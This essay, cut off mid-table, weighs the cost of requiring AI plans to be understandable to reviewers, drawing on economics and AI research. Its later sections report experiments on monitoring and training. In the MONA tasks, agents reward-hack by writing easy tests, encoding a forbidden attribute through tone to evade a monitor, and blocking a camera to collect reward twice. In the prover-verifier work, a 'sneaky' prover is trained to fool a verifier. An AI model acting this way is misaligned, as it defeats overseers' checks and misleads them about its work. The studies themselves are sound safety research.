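In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits with a randomised experiment in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4 percent. Olken had some villages told that an audit was certain, then had engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the roads should have cost. The certainty of an audit reduced unaccounted-for spending by about eight percentage points. Officials in those villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which an audit of building materials would be less likely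 to catch.

Recorded scores can also beat personal judgement. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin, 2013) studied a large American car-loan company that began to score applicants by computer. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan. The gap between the best and worst dealerships also narrowed, which suggests the scores made up for poor local knowledge at the weaker ones.

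These results are compatible with the Indian ones. A credit score draws on the outcomes of thousands of earlier loans, so it gives the lender information that no single employee has. An extra manager who reads the same application brings experience, but usually knows less about the applicant than the person who met him. Whether control helps probably depends on what the reviewer adds.

Hierarchy doesn't always reduce information, either. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why hierarchy boosts brokerage firm analyst team performance*, teams that mix senior and junior stock analysts forecast company earnings more accurately than teams of equals and are less likely to follow the crowd. Massa and Zhang found the reverse among bond funds. The results may differ because a senior analyst on the same team understands the work well enough to improve it, whereas a distant superior can only accept or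 reject it.

### Reporting and understanding

Neither the aid agencies nor the Nigerian ministries were given autonomy at random. DFID had steady political support and a minister in the cabinet, and it may also have attracted people who would have worked well in fragile countries under any rules. USAID staff felt that Congress was hostile and that their budget was never safe. Their fear for the agency was reasonable, since the US government dismantled it in 2025. An agency in that position might have needed impressive numbers to survive, even if collecting them made its projects worse.

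*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 600 officials who bought supplies for the government of Punjab in Pakistan. Some of them, chosen at random, were given more freedom from the auditors who approved their purchases. Those officials paid about 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were largest where the auditor had tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Much of the cost of review in Punjab therefore seems to have come from waiting. A faster auditor could have reduced that cost with the same understanding of the purchases.

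A comprehensibility requirement means that reviewers must understand the plan, and most of these organisations didn't expect that. USAID's managers could approve a count of training sessions without understanding anything about municipal finance. DFID's advisers also had to report, but one person who worked on the project described their reports as richer in content and "not a numbers game". A committee that has to understand a plan might ask for similar explanations, which would make the requirement more like DFID's approach than USAID's. Code review, in which a second programmer reads a program before it goes into use, is an even closer comparison.

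But requiring understanding could also do more harm than requiring reports. A head office that only wants its target met will accept a project that works for reasons it can't follow. The Indian loan officer could keep lending to shopkeepers on instinct as long as they repaid and nobody overruled her. Under a comprehensibility requirement, she would have to explain her instinct before making the first loan.

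## Theory: when a demand for understanding costs much, and when little

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a central planner can never gather the knowledge that good decisions depend on. The Indian loan officer is a small example, since she knew things about her borrowers that people at her head office didn't. If Hayek was right, a plan simple enough for a distant reader to follow must leave something out. Some simple models help to show how much that matters.

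### Hayek's facts and Scott's skills

Hayek says that running an economy would be a matter of calculation if one mind knew every resource and everyone's wishes. But much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. A planner can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision. Hayek adds that economic problems arise only because of change, since an old plan would still work if everything went on as expected.

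The person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argues that prices supply this information. If a tin mine closes, for example, its customers see that tin costs more and use less of it, without needing to know about the closure.

DeLong complains that Scott repeats this argument without acknowledging its source. The index of *Seeing Like a State* lists Hayek six times, but the book never cites his 1945 essay, and it doesn't mention Ludwig von Mises, who was arguing against central planning by 1920. DeLong suspects that Scott was afraid of appearing to argue for free markets. Scott says in his introduction that his conclusions apply to standardisation by markets as much as by bureaucracies, a claim DeLong calls undemonstrated at best. DeLong points out that modern businesses depend on practical skill everywhere, and that the ones that try to do without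 it usually fail.

The political scientist Henry Farrell defended Scott on this point. Farrell (2007) argues in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* that strangers can trade over long distances only if they share standards, and these standards leave out much of what a local buyer would know. In *Scott versus Hayek*, Farrell (2010) quotes an interview in which Scott gives the Chicago grain trade as an example. The great granaries sorted many varieties of grain into two or three grades, and in Scott's account the surrounding region ended up growing a single crop. If so, the grain trade simplified the region without any official having planned it.

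Timothy B. Lee replied to Scott's essay in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* that all human cooperation discards some knowledge. He thinks it matters more whether standards can compete. If supermarket tomatoes taste of rubber, a firm can make money by setting a stricter standard, but not where the state allows only one. In his reply in Cato Unbound (2010), Scott concedes that markets can bring massive gains even as they destroy knowledge. He doubts that the competition will last, because large firms use their wealth and influence to suppress it.

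Lee seems to be right that some simplification is unavoidable, which weakens Scott's broadest complaint about markets. But *Markets and Metis* (Reamer 2024) points out a difference between Hayek and Scott that the argument about markets had obscured. Hayek's examples are mostly facts that would be easy to state, such as a shipper's knowledge that his ship is half empty. By metis, Scott means the sort of knowledge a sailor can't give you in one sentence, such as how to bring that ship up a difficult river. Reamer also observes that prices are a form of legibility, since Hayek compares them to dials that an engineer watches.

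A comprehensibility requirement would cause different problems for local facts and for practical skill. A reviewer can easily understand that a certain clinic has run out of insulin, but she can't read ten thousand such messages before they go out of date. She can instead approve a rule, such as "supply the emptiest clinic first", and let the AI apply it to messages she hasn't read. That doesn't work for the sailor's skill, because nobody knows how to write the rule.

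Hayek would probably have objected to the requirement itself. He thought people constantly benefit from rules and symbols they don't understand, including the price system, and a committee that had to understand the whole tin market before approving it would never approve it. But he was talking about practices that people had built up from earlier successes, so his argument gives much less support to an opaque plan that nobody has tried.

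### The best readable plan and the best plan

Let *P* be all the plans a system could produce, *R* the ones its reviewers can understand, and *V*(*x*) the value of carrying out plan *x*. Every plan in *R* is also in *P*, so

max *V*(*x*) over *R* ≤ max *V*(*x*) over *P*.

The legibility cost is the difference between the two sides. It can't be negative if whoever chooses the plan judges *V* correctly, and it is zero if one of the best plans is readable. *V* has to include everything that matters, including any benefit of people understanding the plan. For example, nurses who understand a delivery plan might be able to rescue it when a lorry breaks down. This raises the value of readable plans but doesn't reverse the inequality.

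The inequality doesn't show how much is lost by requiring a readable plan. Suppose a health ministry is setting up clinics at many sites, which differ in ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road floods and whether the power fails at night. Each condition calls for one of two choices, and a plan scores one point for each correct choice. An opaque plan can be adapted to all ten conditions and scores 10 at every site. A readable plan can be adapted to only three, and the other seven choices have to be the same at every site.

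If each of those seven conditions holds at half the sites, a fixed choice is right half the time, and the readable plan averages 3 + 7 × 0.5 = 6.5 points. If each condition takes its usual value at 90 percent of sites, the plan averages 3 + 7 × 0.9 = 9.3. The reviewers are equally capable in both cases, but the loss from requiring a readable plan falls from 3.5 points to 0.7 because the sites are more alike.

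The readable plan could do even better if the conditions tend to occur at the same sites. If the road nearly always floods where the power fails, a plan that takes account of one condition in effect covers both.

But the example favors the readable plan because it adds up points for separate choices. A clinic might instead work only if all ten choices are right, because any one mistake would spoil the vaccines. If the seven conditions vary independently, the readable plan then works at 48 percent of sites in the uniform case (0.9 to the power of 7) and at fewer than 1 percent in the varied case. Some of Scott's cases look more like this. A Tanzanian family with a new house near a school could still go hungry if the soil was wrong.

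Limiting a readable plan to three conditions is realistic when the right choice about one condition depends on the others, because ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. If the choices are separate, reviewers could probably read ten one-line rules nearly as easily as three. A demand for understanding should therefore do the most harm where places differ a lot and their features interact, and very little where either is missing.

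### When reviewers can't recognise a flaw

All of this assumed that somebody could tell how good each plan was. Suppose now that a readable plan is worth 80, and an opaque plan is worth 100 if it is sound and minus 300 if it hides a flaw. The reviewers can't tell which it is. If *q* is the chance of a flaw, the opaque plan is worth on average

100(1 − *q*) − 300*q* = 100 − 400*q*.

This is more than 80 only if *q* is below 5 percent. At 10 percent, the opaque plan is worth 60. The inequality above still holds because the best opaque plan is still worth 100, but the inequality doesn't help reviewers who can't identify that plan.

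More generally, the opaque plan is better when *q*, the chance of a flaw, is below (*O* − *R*) / (*O* − *F*), where *O* is the plan's value if sound, *F* its value if flawed, and *R* the value of the readable plan. The ministry can therefore also protect itself by limiting the damage a flaw can do, even if it doesn't understand the plan. If it can try the opaque plan at a few sites first, so that a flawed plan ends up worth 0 instead of minus 300, it can tolerate a 20 percent chance of a flaw.

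The comparison so far also overstates the value of the readable plan, because people approve bad plans that they believe they understand. If 2 percent of readable plans hide an equally harmful flaw, a readable plan is worth 72.4 on average and the threshold for the opaque one rises to 6.9 percent. That change is small, but nobody knows *q* for a new kind of plan, which is a much harder problem. People who disagree about the comprehensibility requirement may just be disagreeing about whether *q* is nearer to 1 percent or 20 percent.

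### How searching more plans can make things worse

The chance of a flaw also depends on how the plan was chosen. Suppose one opaque plan in a hundred has a flaw that the evaluator misses and that makes the plan look better than the sound ones. For example, leaving out a safety check makes a budget look smaller. A plan picked at random is worth 96 on average, compared with 80 for the readable plan. But a system that draws up ten plans and submits the best-looking one will submit a flawed plan if any of the ten is flawed.

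| Plans searched | Chance the winner is flawed | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 96 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 80.4 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 62 |
| 100 | 63% | −154 |

With more than five plans, the ministry would do better with the readable plan. The reason is selection error, in which a harder search with a faulty evaluator favours plans whose flaws the evaluator misses, even if the system intends no harm.

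Searching more also finds better plans among the sound ones. The table leaves out this benefit, but it grows slowly. If the values of sound plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten is about 15 points better than average and the best of a hundred only about 25.

Ordinary random errors do much less damage. In 2006 the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler described the "optimizer's curse", in which someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. If the errors are about equally large for all the options, that option is usually still the best bet, though it tends to turn out worse than expected. The serious harm comes when the evaluator overrates the worst plans the most.

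Requiring comprehensible plans can help, since a reviewer who follows a plan may notice that a safety check is missing. But reviewers still have blind spots, and a system that searches thousands of readable plans for the one a committee will like best may find the one whose flaws the committee is most likely to miss. Drexler's open agencies, which generate many plans and discard most of them, would face this problem however clearly the plans were written. One precaution would be to have the final reviewers check plans against criteria the search didn't use.

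### Leaving the decision to whoever knows more

Economists have studied a similar choice in models of delegation, where a boss or regulator decides how much to leave to a better-informed agent. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguish the right to decide from actual control over the decision. A boss who hasn't studied the possible projects will accept whatever her subordinate proposes, so he controls the decision even though she has the right to make it. The more she studies, the more often she overrules him and the less reason he has to look for good projects.

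In a simple version, the boss finds her own favourite project with probability *E*, and it is worth 1 to her. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's project, worth 0.8, if he has found one, and discouragement lowers his chance of finding one to 1 − *E*. On average she gets

*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)².

She gets 0.8 if she never studies the options, 0.7 if she studies them successfully half the time, and 1 if she always does. So moderate review can be worse than no review or extensive review, even without counting the time she spends on it.

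This explains how the bank's extra manager could have made small loans worse, but it fits AI plans less well. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model comes up with her own alternative, whereas a reviewer under a comprehensibility requirement may only be able to reject a plan. A planning system also doesn't get discouraged the way an employee does, though one trained on reviewers' approvals might learn to stop looking for plans they reject.

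Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares letting an agent decide with asking the agent for information and then deciding oneself. Suppose a hospital needs between 0 and 100 boxes of a drug, with every number equally likely. The pharmacist knows the number but always wants ten more boxes than the ministry thinks right, and the ministry can't check what she tells it. If the ministry lets her decide, it sends ten boxes too many every time.

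If the ministry asks her and then decides, it has to allow for exaggeration. She can credibly tell it only whether the hospital needs more or fewer than 30 boxes, and the ministry then sends 65 or 15, the middle of each range. When the hospital needs exactly 30, she would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no reason to lie when the need is above or below 30. These shipments are wrong by 14.5 boxes on average, so the ministry does better to let her decide. But if she wanted 40 boxes too many, the ministry should ignore her and send 50 every time, which would be wrong by 25 boxes on average.

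Dessein finds that delegation is generally better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with what the principal doesn't know. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A comprehensibility requirement is a kind of veto, so this seems to weigh strongly against it, but his model differs from the AI case in two ways that call for caution. Dessein's principal knows how large the conflict is, but people don't know how far an advanced AI system's interests conflict with theirs. His agent gives information that nobody can check, whereas a readable plan is meant to let reviewers check at least some of it.

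*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) comes closest to modelling a requirement that programs be understandable. In its model, a regulator oversees a lender whose credit-scoring program is too complex to read. The regulator can allow only programs simple enough to understand completely, which lets her control everything the program does. Or she can allow any program if a short description of it meets her conditions. She then controls whatever the description covers, and the lender chooses the rest.

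When errors count by their squares and both sides care about the same borrowers, the comparison is easy to write down. Let *r*ₚ be the part of the regulator's ideal program that the short description can't capture, and *r*ₐ the same part of the lender's ideal program. Her losses are then

- with readable programs only: the average of *r*ₚ²
- with complex programs and a checked description: the average of (*r*ₚ − *r*ₐ)².

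If the regulator and the lender would agree on the details, the second loss is zero and requiring full readability has no benefit. The first loss is zero if her ideal program is simple enough to fit the description, and requiring readability then has no downside for her. Blattner and colleagues conclude that requiring full transparency can be best only when the regulator's ideal program is easier to describe simply than her disagreement with the lender is.

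How much a regulator learns about a lender's program depends greatly on which description she asks for. In one of their examples, borrowing against a house is a good sign about a customer in normal times and a bad sign in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions learns nothing useful from a description that covers only past defaults, because the lender can go on treating this borrowing as a good sign. She should ask about where she and the lender are likely to disagree, even if that gives her a worse summary of the whole program.

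A test on credit records used a scoring program trained on more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 facts about each. Without restrictions, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, to 3.5, and made predictions considerably worse. With a complex model and a general-purpose description of it, the gap fell to 0.9 points. With a description aimed at the gap, it almost disappeared.

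This is good evidence that full readability can be a poor way to control a complex program, even from the regulator's point of view. But the regulator knew what she was worried about. A ministry could ask a planning system for a description that helps it check for theft or neglect of rural clinics, but not for one that targets a flaw nobody has thought of. Reviewers who read the whole plan might notice such a flaw.

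### Why a simple model is often as good

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people assume too readily that a model must give up accuracy to be understandable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that for structured data with meaningful variables, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Her example is a rule a few lines long, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. Rudin also warns against keeping an opaque model and adding an explanation of it. A completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler one must misdescribe the model in some cases.

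*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proposes a theory of why simple models do so well. It defines the Rashomon set as all the models under consideration whose error is within a small margin of the best one's, and the Rashomon ratio as the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set. If the ratio is large, many of the models are good, and a simple one is more likely to be among them.

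Suppose there are 100,000 possible models and 1 percent of them are good. If the simple models are scattered among the rest at random, Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 simple models are enough for at least a 99 percent chance that at least one is good. If only 0.1 percent of the models are good, it takes 5,156.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample. Their more realistic argument needs every complex model to have a simple one close to it, and small changes in a model to cause only small changes in its error. Nobody can check directly whether a simple model will do well on future data, but there is a useful indirect sign. When several very different methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

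Noise makes this more likely. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) finds that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how people train models on them. This may help explain why simple models do well in criminal justice, health care and lending, where outcomes are hard to predict.

In the clinic example, a plan simple enough to understand can do as well as any other when the records are noisy. Suppose the ministry's record of each condition is right only 80 percent of the time. A plan that follows the records on all ten conditions scores 8 on average. A plan that follows them only on the three evenly split conditions, and makes the usual choice on the seven that take their usual value at 90 percent of sites, scores 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.9 = 8.7. No plan based on those records can do better, however complicated, because on those seven conditions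 the usual choice is right more often than the record.

The theory applies less clearly to plans than to predictions. A slightly inaccurate credit score is usually still useful, but moving one train in a timetable by five minutes could put it on a single track with an oncoming train. A plan with many interdependent parts may have few good alternatives, and no simple one close to it. The theory also defines a simple model as one from a smaller or more restricted class, which doesn't make it understandable. A short formula can be hard for a committee to understand, while a long plan made of familiar steps can be easy to follow.

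### Simple plans, complex plans and changed conditions

Neither simplicity nor complexity implies that a plan is brittle, the opposite of robust. Scott's readers may conclude that simple plans are brittle, and people who distrust opaque computer models may conclude the same of complex ones.

If a drought reverses the seven conditions that the readable plan ignores, so that each takes its old usual value at only 10 percent of sites, the plan's score falls from 9.3 to 3.7. An opaque plan that rechecks all ten conditions at every site still scores 10. But an opaque plan consisting of a huge list of instructions for each site, based on last year's survey, is almost as brittle as the readable plan, despite being far more detailed. After the drought, the survey is wrong about each of the seven conditions for at least 80 percent of sites, so this plan scores at most 4.4.

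A simple plan can also respond to change. One example is the rule of topping up every hospital to thirty days' stock, though it would still fail if the roads closed for two months. The scattered strips of land in the Russian village of Novoselok were complicated and robust.

Models in the same Rashomon set do about equally well on the data used to compare them, but they can behave very differently on new data. A simple model might rely on something that is about to change while a complex one doesn't, or the other way round, so the theory of equally good models doesn't help to choose between them when conditions change.

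Robustness often depends more on spare capacity than on simplicity. Reamer cites Nassim Taleb's argument that long-established practices contain redundancies that look wasteful in the short run but help people survive shocks. A second supplier for a medicine costs money every year but helps only when the first one fails. A system that chooses plans by how they perform under expected conditions will drop the second supplier whether or not the plan is readable. Reviewers could notice the omission more easily in a readable plan, if they thought to look for it.

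## Experiments that measure what understandable plans and answers cost AI systems

In the clinic example, a readable plan lost either 0.7 or 3.5 points out of 10, but those losses came from numbers chosen for illustration. Researchers have measured the loss in working AI systems by giving a planner, a language model or a driving program the same task with and without a requirement that someone be able to understand the result, then comparing the scores. They mean quite different things by "understand", and the loss varies a lot with the meaning. Fewer researchers have then changed the conditions to see which version performs better, so there is less evidence about brittleness than about average performance.

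### Plans that a person would expect

A robot's best plan can confuse someone whose understanding of the situation is out of date. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University calls a plan explicable if it is close to the one the observer expects. A robot with a surprising plan can either switch to a more explicable one or tell the observer what has changed.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that weighs these options against each other. It looks for the plan and explanation that minimise

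*E* + α(*C* − *C*₀),

where *E* is the number of facts the robot has to explain, *C* is the cost of the plan it carries out, *C*₀ is the cost of its best plan, and α is the weight the designer gives to extra cost. After the explanation, the plan must be the best one available as far as the observer knows.

In the main example, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander whose map predates the collapse. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot's most efficient route goes through gaps where walls have fallen, but it would have to explain three changes to the map. It could also clear some of the rubble and take a route closer to the expected one, which is less efficient but requires explaining only one change.

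The researchers had 27 people play the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a plan marked on them and judged whether it was the best plan, earning points for a right answer and losing a few for asking to see an explanation. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and took one correction. Plans that already looked best on the commander's own map cost 16 and needed no explanation, so meeting people's expectations nearly tripled the cost. That ratio is rough because the averages come from different sets of trials.

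If the averages all described the same map, the formula would select the best plan with its full explanation whenever α was above 0.5, meaning that saving two units of plan cost matters more than sparing the commander one correction.

Participants also asked for an explanation of the expected plans about a third of the time, although their own maps showed that no plan was better. Compromise plans made the explanations shorter but don't seem to have made people less likely to want one, since participants asked about these plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans.

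The commander could have understood the best plan with a correct map, so the loss measures how much the robot gave up to fit outdated beliefs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on human-aware planning, also describes a stricter approach in which the robot keeps its best plan and looks for the explanation that takes the least effort to convey and makes people expect that plan. All the extra effort then goes into the explanation. Finding one can be slow. In one simulated bartending problem with ten differences between the robot's model and the person's, the 2017 planner took more than 90 minutes.

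A hospital committee that expects weekly deliveries may be in the commander's position if it hasn't heard that demand now changes from day to day. Telling the committee about the change would waste less than going back to weekly deliveries. But a plan made of thousands of interdependent decisions might need far more than 2.5 corrections, and the formula assigns the thousandth correction the same difficulty as the first. Chakraborti and colleagues also didn't test how well the expected plans worked if the building changed again.

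### Showing where a robot is going

Roboticists often use "legible" more narrowly, for behaviour that lets an observer guess the robot's goal early. A legible robot might take a detour to avoid seeming to head for the wrong room. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) measured the cost of such detours in nine standard planning tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving around a grid.

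Their observer was a program that scored four possible goals. For each goal, it divided the length of the shortest plan by the length of the shortest plan that included the actions seen so far. If the shortest route to the kitchen takes 10 steps, and the shortest one that includes the robot's first moves takes 12, the kitchen scores 10/12. If those moves double the shortest route to the laboratory, the laboratory scores 1/2, so the program rates the kitchen as more likely. The researchers generated up to 200 plans for the true goal and picked the one that made that goal easiest to recognise.

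On average, the most legible of 200 plans scored 1.54 times as high for legibility as the shortest plan and was 2.09 times as long. With a small penalty for length, those ratios fell to 1.16 and 1.36. A larger penalty removed nearly all of the extra length and nearly all of the gain in legibility. Results varied widely between tasks. When the observer could see everything, plans for a campus task were 32 percent more legible and 10 percent longer, while plans for stacking blocks became about six times as long.

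The blocks result should probably not be used to estimate how much longer plans must be for people to understand them. Persiani and Hellström explain that in some tasks a planner can keep raising its legibility score by repeating loops of actions. A person seems unlikely to learn more from watching a robot shuffle blocks back and forth. The result looks like selection error, since searching 200 plans instead of 50 raised the legibility score from 1.31 to 1.54 but the length from 1.36 to 2.09. No people took part in the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the score reflects real understanding.

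Persiani and Hellström also hid up to 80 percent of the details of the robot's actions from the observer. On the grid, the chosen plans then became 2.59 times as long but gained only 12 percent in legibility. The experiment limited what the observer knew and did not change the world the robot acted in, so it provides little evidence about brittleness.

One way to limit the loss of efficiency is to be legible only when it matters. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a work on robot motion, describes giving legibility more weight in ambiguous situations and efficiency more weight otherwise. The problem is less pressing when a committee reviews written plans, because it can read the goal on the first page.

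### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the reward doesn't quite match what people want, the system may earn it in a way they would object to, which researchers call reward hacking. People can correct this if they notice it, but they may not notice reward hacking that takes several steps.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method meant to prevent such tricks even when nobody can detect them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises

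*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,

where *r*₁ is the reward for the present step and the other terms are the rewards for later steps. A MONA agent learns to maximise

*r*₁ + *A*₁,

where *A*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the present step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can foresee the payoff.

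The Google DeepMind researchers tested the method on a coding task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. An AI judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough, and the program's reward depended on passing them. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 1.0 on easy tests or 0.6 on thorough ones. The ordinary agent gets a total of 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so it learns to write easy tests. The MONA agent gets 0.9 for writing either kind, so its reward doesn't favor easy tests.

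The trained agents behaved much like this. The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent when each was graded on its own tests, but it did badly, and worse than the MONA agent, on good tests that the researchers had held back.

In another task, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewrite. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any rewrite that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a teacher who was Welsh, and should be accepted, favourably, but for one who was English and had the same income and expenses, it stressed how little money was left over. This agent scored above the maximum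 possible without using nationality, while the MONA agent roughly reached that maximum.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the nationality on each application but kept the right decision the same. The ordinary agent did much worse, while the MONA agent, whose training limited it to foreseeable steps, did as well as before. This is a small test of brittleness, and it changed exactly the fact that the ordinary agent had learned to exploit, so it doesn't show that MONA agents cope better with change in general.

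In the longest task, an agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with a box, then push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that looked only one step ahead didn't learn this trick, but agents with a long enough horizon did. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, a range of horizons worked without leading to cheating.

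### What MONA might miss

A MONA agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. In the coding and loan tasks this was no real loss, since the ordinary agent's extra reward came from cheating. The researchers designed all three tasks to have a bad hidden strategy, so the results can't show how often MONA would miss an excellent one that was impossible to foresee.

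Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of what MONA might miss. The Go program played the move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It baffled top players, who thought it looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would hardly have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

Surprising moves are unusually safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. A baffling hospital supply plan with a high score could be sound, like Move 37, or it could score well only because of a gap in the scoring. The value of MONA, like the choice between readable and opaque plans, therefore depends on how often such plans have hidden flaws.

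The overseer doesn't have to devise the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an overseer will often be right to approve a step after seeing why it would help, which is usually easier than planning it. An overseer could also commission a research team or open a prediction market to judge the step. The overseer could then approve more strategies, but would have to trust the team's or the market's judgement.

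Letting the overseer look at results is more dangerous. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decision that a second, fixed model then made, the agent went back to hiding the nationality in its wording. MONA therefore has to do without some real-world feedback during training. An overseer who doesn't know that a road floods may approve deliveries along it, and the agent won't learn to avoid the road from lorries that get stuck at a later step. People could correct the overseer between training runs if they heard about the lorries. In the grid task, the researchers tested random errors in the overseer's estimates, but not a consistent mistake of this kind.

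These experiments also had no human overseer, since AI judges and formulas provided the approval. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Language models can also become harder to understand when people train them only to be right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors were slower and made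 more mistakes with the trained model's solutions than with those from before this training.

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, which must be correct when it plays a helpful role and incorrect when it plays a sneaky one. The verifier then trains again with the sneaky solutions added to its examples, and the next round begins. A correct solution counts as understandable if the verifier accepts it and rejects similar solutions that are wrong.

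After the last round, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. The prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60 percent for the legible model and 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness, so the legible model gave a quarter fewer correct answers.

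The result depended on how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. The game worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the prover became both weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but people found its solutions hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have helped. If the pattern is real, requiring AI systems to satisfy a verifier could reduce their performance more as the gap in capability between them and the verifier grows.

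The game also trained a model to write convincing but incorrect solutions. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong step, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of these flaws in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

Robustness in this work mostly means that the verifier is hard to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky models to attack it, and the attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. These attacks don't show how well the helpful prover would do on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

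### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could keep its working separate from the proof it shows to the checker. Kim and Lee have since tried something similar with two models. They train one, the solver, only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer.

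On a set of 1,024 maths problems, the solver alone got 57.0 percent right and the solver with its translator got 56.9 percent, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's version of the older method got only 22.3 percent. That is a much larger loss than in the original experiment, and Kim and Lee think it may be partly because the prover does no separate reasoning before it writes its proof. If so, some of the accuracy that seems to be lost to legibility is lost because the model has to think and explain in the same text.

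A translator that has to keep every answer could learn to make wrong ones convincing. Kim and Lee guard against this in training, where they know the right answers, by lowering the translator's reward when it makes a wrong answer look especially convincing. But they didn't have people judge the results, and report only that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, so it isn't certain that the new method keeps the gain in human understanding as well as the accuracy.

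Separating the two jobs changes the kind of simplification involved. The older method can push the model towards problems and methods it can explain, which resembles simplifying the plan itself. The newer one keeps the answer unchanged and adds a simplified account of it. In mathematics this is nearly harmless, because a valid proof establishes the answer even if the solver found it another way. But a supply plan directly affects people, and a translator could describe it clearly while omitting that one clinic gets nothing. Requiring the same "final answer" wouldn't prevent that omission.

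### Readable programs and neural networks on unfamiliar tracks

Some researchers make a system understandable by writing its policy as a short program instead of a neural network. Earlier studies commonly concluded that such programs handle new situations better than networks do. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined several of those studies to see whether readability was the reason.

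One experiment, from 2018, used a car-racing simulator. A program and a neural network each learned to drive on one track, then drove on two others without further training. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the network crashed on the new tracks because it had learned to drive too fast, so they trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of these cautious networks that finished each new track.

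| Track | Readable program | Fast network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
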